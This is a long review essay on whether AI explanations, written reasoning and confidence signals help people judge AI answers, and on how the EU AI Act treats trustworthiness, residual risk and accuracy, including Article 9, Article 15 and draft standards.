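While solving a geometry problem, a language model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and should check again, but this had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important. Other language models, asked to pick out the steps that mattered, did better than a simple baseline but far worse than was possible with the data. Training a model to do this helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

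A low score on this measure doesn't mean that the model could have done without reasoning, because a step scores zero if the model would probably have written something equally useful in its place. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. Written reasoning is therefore probably more informative on hard problems than on those the model could have answered at once.

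Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether looking inside a model helps people predict its behaviour, using odd mistakes that models make in ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of two variables, "max" and "min", had misled it, and when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

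The researchers then described such edits to a second AI and asked whether each would change the first model's behaviour. The second AI did no better with any of three tools for reading internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. This shows that a tool can describe what is active inside a model without explaining what the model does. It doesn't show that such tools are useless, since similar ones have helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular quirk.

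The study also points to a more direct method: changing the input and checking whether the output changes. A hospital that suspects that its tool is responding to the portable scanner can remove the scanner's marks from some images and run them again. The hospital needs access to the tool but doesn't need to know how it works.

### What "The Illusion of Thinking" shows

To support their case, Li and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, for the claim that what looks like reasoning in language models is often pattern matching.

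The Apple researchers gave models puzzles whose difficulty they could control. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models that reason at length did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain difficulty every model's success rate fell to nearly zero. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help.

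Critics objected that the test measured how much the models could write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. If a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, the eight-disk puzzle would take about 325,000 tokens, and the models had at most 64,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a more obvious error, which was that the researchers had counted the models' failures on impossible versions of another puzzle. That puzzle involves ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, and it has no solution for more than five pairs if the boat holds three people.

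In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers. They replied that the models had stopped well short of their limits, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They also pointed out that models already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

That answers the objection about length, but a sudden collapse is still weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning. If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, the chance of completing *L* moves without an error is *p* to the power *L*. A solver who gets each move right 99% of the time would complete the 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts, but the 255 moves for eight disks in 8%. Many people who understand the puzzle would do no better without pen and paper.

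Later models do better on puzzles of this kind. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Success still fell steeply at the hardest levels, and almost no model could solve the Sudokus. Stronger models have been released since that study.

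The paper by Shojaee and colleagues gives Li and colleagues little support on interpretability. A model's failure on a hard puzzle shows that its ability is limited, not that its written reasoning hides how it works. Shojaee and colleagues learned a good deal from that reasoning, such as that models often found the right solution to an easy puzzle early and then kept trying wrong ones. The experiments with hints are much better evidence for Li and colleagues' concern.

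### When do explanations help users catch errors?

Peters and Visser report mixed evidence on whether explanations increase trust, although developers often assume they do. Studies have found more trust, less trust or no difference. Peters and Visser point out that less trust can be a success, because a good explanation may reveal a fault. The inventors of LIME showed this with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing examples of its answers, but only 3 did after also seeing which parts of each picture it had used.

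The fault in that experiment was easy to spot because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. In other studies, explanations made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), in which people judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. AI advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

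An experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 resembled the example of the scan-reading tool. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A normal AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray it had used. The researchers also built biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not act on this.

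Even a fully readable model may not help people judge its answers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see the model's simple formula and others saw only its estimates. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who could see inside the model were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a problem for Rudin's proposal only if it is meant to help users check single answers. Experts who examine a model before release have more time, and can find problems like the asthma rule.

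Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the best account of why results differ. They argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, an explanation made little difference, since people could check the answer without it. In hard mazes, highlighting the suggested route reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that were harder to check helped less, and people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

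An explanation helps people decide when to rely on an answer if checking it takes much less work than doing the task and a wrong answer leaves a flaw that the user can recognise. A highlighted route through a maze meets both conditions, as does a link to a court judgment that a lawyer can open. A heat map over a lung image usually doesn't, because the doctor still has to interpret the image and the map can look reasonable when the diagnosis is wrong. An explanation that users can't check may still impress them, and then it raises their trust without helping them judge the answer.

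Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In an experiment with 308 people, adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. People can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. If developers train models to write more consistent explanations without making the answers more accurate, users will lose that clue.

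### Do confidence signals work better?

A statement of confidence is easier to use than an explanation, because the user doesn't have to understand how the system reached its answer. Chatbots rarely state their confidence unprompted, so people usually judge answers by other signs. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, with the confidence of people who read its responses.

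People overestimated how likely the model's answers were to be right, and they were worse than the model's own probabilities at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, using phrases that ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", people overestimated the answers less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the model's internal probabilities contained useful information about its reliability that its usual wording left out.

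The way an AI words its uncertainty can affect how much people rely on its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

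Phrases that express uncertainty help only if the model uses them where it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check, and if it sounds confident when it is wrong, its mistakes are harder to catch. Developers can test a model's calibration, or how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, before release.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not improve the final decision. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that people who were shown a model's confidence followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate. People tended to struggle with the same cases as the model, so they had no better answers to replace its low-confidence ones. A doctor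 who sees "55% sure" beside an alert can help the patient only by finding something the tool missed or ordering another test.

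## Does the EU AI Act equate trustworthiness with acceptable risk?

Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission wrongly treated an AI system with acceptable risks as a trustworthy one. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the AI Act requires a check that includes deciding whether the risk that remains after safeguards (the "residual risk") is acceptable. Doctors, for example, can't check every answer an AI tool gives, so they and their patients depend partly on whoever made that check.

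In ordinary life, trustworthiness and acceptable risk don't always occur together. Lending ten euros to an unreliable friend can be an acceptable risk if losing the money wouldn't matter. A patient may trust a surgeon completely and still refuse an operation as too dangerous. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what people stand to gain and lose, while trustworthiness depends on the qualities of the person or thing they rely on.

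### From "trustworthy" to "acceptable"

Laux and colleagues trace the change through the Commission's documents. The 2019 expert guidelines mentioned the acceptability of risks, mostly as a limit on the seven requirements. For example, developers were to prevent "unacceptable harm" and to abandon a design if it required an indefensible trade-off between ethical principles. The 2020 White Paper discussed trust at length but did not mention the acceptability of risks.

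In the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the argument rests on three passages:

1. One recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose) called for a conformity assessment before sale, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".
2. Another recital explained that the requirements for high-risk systems should keep them from posing "unacceptable risks" to important public interests.
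3. Article 9 required that any residual risk be "judged acceptable".

So a system became trustworthy by passing the assessment, and it passed if its risks were acceptable. The proposal didn't state this so directly, and acceptable risk wasn't the only condition, since providers also had to meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. But the reading is fair, because the second passage says the purpose of all those requirements was to keep risks acceptable.

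Laux and colleagues also object that this treats trustworthiness as all-or-nothing. Because a risk is either acceptable or not, a system is judged either trustworthy or not on the day the provider puts it on sale. They think trustworthiness has to be maintained over time, through repeated checks, communication with the public and ways of holding people to account. They apply the term to the institutions that use AI as well as to the technology. If a hospital ignored patients' complaints about the scan-reading tool, its use of the tool would become less trustworthy even though the software had not changed.

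### How much of the criticism applies to the final Act?

The EU AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, according to Article 1 in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, shows that this year's amendments kept that aim. Article 1 mentions trustworthy AI and protection from harm separately, which suggests that they are different things, but the Act doesn't define "trustworthy".

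The Act also keeps the link between trustworthiness and the conformity assessment. *Recital 123*, from the online copy by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, contains the sentence from the 2021 proposal unchanged. Under Recital 46, the purpose of the requirements is still to avoid unacceptable risks.

The objection about timing is weaker, because the current text in the European Commission's *Article 9* makes risk management a "continuous iterative process" that lasts as long as the system does. The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says this monitoring is especially important for systems that keep learning after sale, and that providers must report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of the laws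 that protect fundamental rights.

The 2021 proposal already provided for monitoring after sale, so Laux and colleagues overstated the point. Their broader idea of maintaining trustworthiness still goes further than the Act. A provider can satisfy Article 72 by collecting data on performance and compliance, without asking patients anything or answering their complaints.

Lawmakers have also softened the monitoring rules. The 2024 version of the Act's *Chapter IX*, which contains Article 72, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, three months before the requirements for Annex III systems take effect.

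Another criticism was that the proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and inspectors, but none for the people an AI system makes decisions about. The final Act gives these people the right to complain to a national authority and to ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. These rights help people after a decision has affected them, but don't give anyone a say in which risks are acceptable.

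### Who judges whether a risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider decides first, and for many systems nobody else has to agree before the product goes on sale.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 125*, lawmakers limited outside assessment of AI unrelated to product safety, at least at first, because independent certifiers have less experience with its risks than with product safety. The developer of a tool that ranks job applicants would normally assess it alone, while the scan-reading tool, as a medical device, would usually need an outside check.

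Laux and colleagues call this approach paternalistic because experts decide on behalf of everyone else. Its defenders argue that the public and politicians regularly misjudge the costs and benefits of new technologies. The counter-argument is that knowing more about a risk doesn't entitle anyone to more political power over it. An engineer can estimate how often a recruitment tool will wrongly reject disabled applicants, but can't use engineering to determine how many wrongful rejections a society should tolerate.

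Outside assessors don't fully solve this. Under the 2021 proposal, they charged the provider a fee, and the provider seemed free to choose among them. An assessor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, especially if a few large developers account for most of the work.

The draft European standard on AI risk management lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, for comment in May. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider could tolerate 5 missed diagnoses per 1,000 scans and another 20, and both could follow the standard if they set their criteria properly and kept to them.

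The draft is based on product-safety methods and treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition works better for a missed tumour than for discrimination. A company can't easily rate the severity of treating one group of applicants unfairly, and a low probability doesn't make the treatment fair. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but the annex is "informative", meaning providers don't have to follow it.

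Some flexibility is unavoidable, because no single threshold could suit both exam scoring and cancer detection. But if this draft becomes a harmonised standard in its present form, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply even though they chose their own thresholds.

### "As far as possible" or "reasonably" acceptable?

Lawmakers also disagreed about how hard providers must try to reduce risks before judging the rest acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, compared the Commission's text with the amendments that Parliament proposed. The final Act combines elements of both:

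| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk must be | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Design must eliminate or reduce risks | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved "when relevant" | Not mentioned |

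The Commission took the phrase "as far as possible" from EU law on medical devices, where it means reducing risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission left that qualification out of Article 9.

The provider of the scan-reading tool could eliminate missed diagnoses by having it flag every patient, but then the tool would be useless. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Turning its power down far enough would make it safer, but it would no longer cut.

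The phrase had already caused trouble over whether manufacturers could consider costs. In 2010 the Commission objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safeguard against the risk. After the standard changed, the trade body for certifiers reported that nobody knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep considering costs but to put the calculations in a separate document. A rule meant to be strict had encouraged companies to hide how they made decisions, which is unlikely to build trust.

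Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness like the one courts use in negligence cases. The test depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would make the activity less useful. They would weight the test towards safety, and suggest the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

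The difference can be put as a formula. Let *C* be the cost of a safeguard, *B* the value of the harm it would prevent, and *d* the disproportion that the rule tolerates. The provider must add the safeguard if

*C* ≤ *d* × *B*

Suppose a safeguard would prevent €200,000 of harm. In a plain comparison of costs and benefits, *d* is 1, so the provider can refuse to spend €300,000 on it. If *d* is 3, the provider must spend up to €600,000. If providers must reduce risks as far as possible whatever the cost, *d* has no upper limit. Some risk managers raise *d* as the risk grows, which suits AI systems that might very rarely do enormous harm.

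Few courts would calculate this precisely, and someone still has to put a value on the harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this is the main objection to their proposal. Companies have an interest in deciding that safeguards cost too much, and unlike courts they have no public authority to weigh other people's rights. The stricter wording doesn't avoid the problem, because companies still have to stop adding safeguards at some point. They tend to stop at the "state of the art", which the draft standard describes as what people in the field generally accept as good practice. Good practice can change for commercial reasons. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

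The final wording doesn't settle the matter. "As far as technically feasible" makes no allowance for cost. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" between the measures. A provider could cite either part. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a later article on the final text, also says further guidance is needed.

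Dropping Parliament's reference to outside experts and stakeholders was probably a greater loss than dropping reasonableness. Guidance or court decisions can bring reasonableness back, but nothing in Article 9 now obliges a provider to ask the people who will bear the risk. Article 9 also no longer requires providers to tell users about the residual risks, as the 2021 version did, although Article 13 still requires instructions that cover foreseeable risks.

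### Is acceptable risk a good enough proxy?

Ho and Caals (2024) defend the Act's approach in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*. They treat its requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness", signs that people can check because they can't observe trustworthiness directly. The requirements are meant to assure people that a system won't harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

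On this view, trustworthiness belongs to the whole arrangement, not just the software. Providers, deployers, national authorities and EU bodies each do some of the checking so that patients don't have to, since nobody could function if they had to investigate everything they relied on. Ho and Caals add that an opaque system may still deserve to be given a task if other safeguards are in place, because explainability is only one of several conditions.

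A regulator can use acceptable risk as a test of trustworthiness without confusing the two, just as a school can use exam results without equating them with education. Acceptable risk is a fairly good proxy for trustworthiness when the harm is physical and countable. It is a poor proxy if the provider sets a lenient threshold, or if the assessor wants to keep the provider as a customer, because the paperwork can then be in order even though the system doesn't deserve trust.

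Ho and Caals's own example of a hospital shows another limit. The hospital's procedures may be complete and up to date, but people may still not trust it if they doubt that the staff care about patients or will follow the procedures. An assessment of documents would miss these doubts.

They also accept that the standard proxies are inadequate for systems still being tested, either in real-world conditions or in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop AI under a regulator's supervision. For these systems, they want trust to come from the participants' cooperation, which depends on companies joining. Few are likely to join, according to a September article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog about constitutional law. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are safe from administrative fines, but they remain liable for any harm and get little in return beyond guidance.

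### The "displaced trust" critique

Even a perfect proxy would show only that a system deserved trust. In a chapter of *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025), Mehmet Unver argues that the Act replaces human trust with compliance. Unver warns of a "trust gap" between systems designed to be trusted and systems people actually trust. A patient may accept that the scan-reading tool has passed every test and still feel uneasy about a hospital that uses it.

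Unver's remedy is to involve the public, for example through citizens' panels on AI oversight or by giving civil society groups a role in writing standards. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and Trust* makes a similar case for healthcare, where trust also depends on personal relationships and on how patients see the intentions of the people behind a tool. It proposes a bill of rights for AI.

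One reply is that this is too much to expect of a law. Contracts, audits and penalties can force a company to behave in a trustworthy way, but Laux and colleagues concede that these measures can't make people trust it. They object more to the Commission's promise that the Act would produce trust than to the Act's failure to do so.

Another reply is that people trust some technologies that experts regulate. Most passengers board a plane without having had a say in how safe it must be. But aviation has a long public safety record and independent investigations of accidents, while many AI systems have neither. Passengers and engineers also largely agree on what counts as a crash, whereas people disagree much more about what counts as an unfair job rejection. The case for involving the public is therefore strongest when people's rights are at risk.

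In the same collection, Chiara Toscano argues, by contrast, that the law should build in distrust of those who develop and use AI, because people can reasonably trust a system only if someone has been suspicious on their behalf. This seems a better guide for lawmakers because it gives them something they can do, such as ordering independent audits, and doesn't require them to manage the public's feelings.

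### Does regulation make people trust AI more?

Stanford's *Beyond Digital Pessimism* says that EU digital law as a whole shares the Act's premise that safeguards lead to trust, and trust to use. The correlation between trust in institutions and acceptance of risk would give this premise only limited support even if it were clear which causes the other.

The studies that found this correlation concern risks that the public finds acceptable, whereas Article 9 concerns risks that a provider judges acceptable. Even if public acceptance led to trust, a provider's acceptance would not do so unless the public agreed with the provider.

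Laux and colleagues reviewed research on AI in the public sector to find out what affects trust. In April 2022 they searched two databases and found 541 different papers. They kept 71, of which 38 were mainly normative (about what ought to happen) and 33 mainly empirical. They then narrowed these to 13 normative and 9 empirical papers about citizens' trust in public institutions that use AI.

The normative papers mostly favoured public accountability and participation. Several empirical results should worry anyone who hopes to produce trust by regulation:

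- **Human involvement.** In a Japanese experiment on care plans for nursing patients, more people trusted a plan made with AI if they were told that a human was still involved in the decision.
- **Transparency.** In a study of forecasts about world events and reoffending, making an algorithm transparent had little effect on how far people trusted it.
- **Use.** Chinese citizens who had just used a tax office's AI voice assistant, "Tax Baby", did not trust the government significantly more as a result.
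- **Support for AI.** In an American survey, people's trust in the organisations that develop and manage AI did not predict whether they supported its development.

The result on human involvement is the most useful to a regulator but also the easiest to abuse. A human who approves whatever the AI recommends may reassure people just as much as one who checks each recommendation carefully. The experiments on reliance showed that human review can even make an accurate system's results worse. A rule that requires human oversight could therefore increase trust without making the system more trustworthy.

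People's trust also depended on the task. In another Japanese study, participants trusted government chatbots less with questions about parenting than with questions about sorting waste. Americans in one experiment were less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm would judge it, although they recognised that the process might be quicker and cheaper. Yet in the forecasting study, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from human experts. Perhaps people welcome an algorithm as an adviser but not as a judge. A law that covers uses as different as recruitment and border control can hardly take account of such differences.

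This evidence is thin. None of the empirical papers had participants from the EU, and Laux and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other places or times. The papers date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. None of the experiments described in the review compared people's trust in AI with and without a law to regulate it.

That comparison is not yet possible for the AI Act because its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A survey today can measure how people react to the promise of regulation but not to the regulation itself. Once the requirements apply, researchers will need to ask about particular systems, because someone who says they trust "AI" may be thinking of a translation app. They will also need to compare the answers with how well those systems work, because certificates might make people trust good and bad systems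 equally.

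## Does the EU AI Act equate trustworthiness with accuracy?

Li and colleagues argue that the AI Act relies too heavily on accuracy as a sign of trustworthiness. The Act's wording only partly supports this. Accuracy is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and in that requirement it means more than the share of correct outputs. But providers have to declare a measured level of accuracy and don't have to declare how many errors users catch or how well users understand the outputs. Companies and inspectors may therefore come to treat the accuracy figure as the main test.

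### What does "accuracy" mean in the Act?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must state the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. These instructions go to the deployer, such as a hospital, not to its patients.

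The Act never defines accuracy. The clearest explanation is in the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, which Frohnapfel and colleagues quote. In the request, accuracy means a system's capability to do the task its developers designed it for, and it "should not be confused with 'statistical accuracy'". Statistical accuracy, the narrower sense, is only one possible metric. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that Article 15 is about performance, which the Act defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. (Accuracy in data protection law is a separate duty.)

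Under the broader meaning of accuracy, a tool that never raises an alarm would fail Article 15 even with 98% statistical accuracy, because its purpose is to find disease. A tool that responds to the portable scanner would also fail if its intended purpose included hospitals that use such scanners differently. Accuracy in this sense covers some of what critics want from trustworthiness.

The performance requirement covers a system's results but not the reasons behind them. The provider also describes the system's intended purpose, and can make the requirement easier to meet by describing that purpose narrowly.

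### Which provisions go beyond accuracy?

Several other articles concern the qualities that an accuracy score leaves out:

| Provision | What it requires | Closest quality | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Interpretability | Whether anyone can trace how the system reached the output |
| Article 14 | People overseeing the system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it | Appropriate reliance | Whether they actually catch errors |
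| Article 50 | People know when they are dealing with AI or looking at synthetic content | Disclosure | Whether the content is correct or well grounded |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | Interpretability | Whether the explanation is faithful |

Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems. "Interpret" in Article 13 could mean understanding what an output means or understanding what produced it. For example, a doctor who sees "80%" beside an alert on a medical image may need to know that about 80 in 100 patients with that score have the disease, or may need to know what in the image produced the score. A provider could argue that explaining what the score means is enough, because Article 13 calls for information that helps explain outputs only "where applicable". So the Act does not ban opaque systems from high-risk uses.

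Article 14 requires providers to design and supply the system so that its overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A doctor who knows about automation bias can still accept a false alarm, but neither article requires anyone to measure how many wrong outputs overseers accept or how many right ones they reject.

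The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses 40% of false matches, both will miss 16% if their mistakes are independent, but closer to 40% if the same lookalikes tend to fool them.

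Article 50 applies well beyond high-risk systems, and most of it has been in force since August 2026. Synthetic-content generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the rules on marking that content, according to the European Parliament's research service. Li and colleagues object that such labels do little to help people judge an answer. They also argue that notices like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protect the company more than they help the user. Article 50 doesn't require such notices, since a chatbot can comply by disclosing that it is a chatbot.

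Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, so a rejected job applicant could use it. It does not apply to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, so a patient could not use it if a scan-reading tool missed their tumour.

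The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer might answer that the software ranked the applicant 340th out of 400, and that staff read only the top 50 applications. That answer would be useful to the applicant, but it wouldn't explain why the software gave that rank.

No provision directly requires an output to be well grounded. Article 10 comes closest, because it requires that data be relevant and sufficiently representative and that providers examine it for biases. A careful provider might notice that most scans of ill patients came from the portable scanner. But if the tool performed well under the conditions described in its instructions, the provider could meet the accuracy requirement without learning what the tool responds to.

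### How does a provider arrive at a figure?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe four choices a provider must make to claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, whether to combine them, which data are suitable for measuring them, and what threshold to set for an acceptable result. Each choice includes a judgement about which errors matter most. The Act requires providers to justify their metrics in the technical documentation, but doesn't specify which metrics to use or what the justification should contain.

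Combining metrics can hide the judgement. A common combined metric, the F-score, is calculated from precision (*P*, the share of alarms that are right) and recall (*R*, the share of ill people found):

F = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

A higher β gives more weight to recall. Suppose two tools each examine 10,000 people, of whom 200 are ill:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 120 | 180 |
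| Ill people missed | 80 | 20 |
| False alarms | 80 | 220 |
| Precision | 60% | 45% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Statistical accuracy | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| F-score, β = 1 | 60% | 60% |
| F-score, β = 2 | 60% | 75% |

With β set to 1, the tools look equally good, although A misses four times as many ill people. A does better on statistical accuracy, while B does better with β set to 2. The provider of B could truthfully declare a level of 97.6%, 90%, 75%, 60% or 45%, depending on the metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest reporting metrics separately so that outsiders can see the trade-off, but the provider must still decide the lowest acceptable score on each.

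The test data can matter as much as the metric. Developers often try to keep the proportions of certain groups the same in the training and test data. When they have several characteristics to balance, they may get the proportions of women and of dark-skinned patients right but include hardly any dark-skinned women. If a tool is right about 36 of 40 such women, its measured accuracy for them is 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 77% to 96%. For a tool that is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, the range is only about 93% to 96%.

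Some datasets contain several images of the same patient. If these are split between the training and test data, the test score may not reflect how well the tool will work on new patients. Separating the data by patient avoids this problem but makes it harder to balance the kinds of images.

The provider must then decide what score is good enough. A natural comparison is with people doing the same job, but that could mean the average doctor or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software replacing dermatologists' annual checks of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologists. A lower standard might be enough for software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. If a tool has no human equivalent, the provider must judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

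Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think this variety makes a single legal threshold unworkable. They are probably right, but without one, an "appropriate level of accuracy" depends partly on which errors the provider decides are acceptable, much as the provider decides what residual risk is acceptable under Article 9.

### What if another equally accurate model would disagree?

Even a well-chosen accuracy figure can't show whether a decision about one person depended on an arbitrary choice during development. Another equally accurate model might have selected a rejected applicant for an interview. Frohnapfel and colleagues call this problem predictive multiplicity.

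They propose a measure called the conflict ratio. The provider trains many versions of a model, keeps those with accuracy close to the best, and counts how many predict each outcome for a person. If *n*₁ versions predict one outcome and *n*₀ the other, the ratio is

*c* = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀)

If 130 of 200 versions would invite an applicant and 70 would reject them, the conflict ratio is 0.35. The maximum is 0.5, when the versions are evenly split.

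The measured agreement depends heavily on how the provider varies the versions. In one experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the cases had random labels, so comparable models should have split evenly on them. Models trained on the same sample agreed far too often, even when the researchers trained 10,000 of them with different settings. Training just 200 models on resampled data revealed much more of the disagreement. A provider that only changes the settings could therefore report misleadingly high agreement.

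In another experiment, the researchers used data on criminal defendants from the debate over the COMPAS risk score. With 500 models, about 48% of people received a different prediction from at least one model. An exhaustive search that found over 2 million comparable models raised this to 52%. Both percentages include people for whom only one model gave a different prediction, so the conflict ratio is more informative about a particular person.

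The results also depend on which models count as comparable. In an experiment on predicting whether Americans had a job, the best model was 77.6% accurate, and the researchers included models up to 10 percentage points worse. Few employers would consider 68% accuracy as good as 78%, so some of the disagreement came from plainly worse models.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act already calls for something like this, because the technical documentation must include accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". The wording supports this reading because it mentions persons separately from groups. But the matching duty in Article 13 applies only "when appropriate", and a provider usually can't know whom its customers will assess. The researchers therefore suggest giving deployers a tool to calculate the ratio themselves, though they accept that using it would go beyond deployers'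 current duties.

Their proposal would fill a gap. An employer could give an applicant a completely faithful explanation under Article 86 without mentioning that a third of equally accurate models would have produced a different decision. A high conflict ratio would give the employer a reason to examine the application independently, although it wouldn't show which models were right.

### What have the standards bodies produced?

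Technical standards could settle some of what the Act leaves open. In its European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission lists accuracy, transparency and human oversight as separate subjects on which it has requested standards. The European standards bodies are covering all three in a planned series called the "AI trustworthiness framework", or prEN 18229. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

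The plan has changed. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act*, an earlier overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, shows two parts, with accuracy and robustness together in the second. The series now has at least four:

| Part | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | In development in July 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft with a publication date of January 2027 in Germany |
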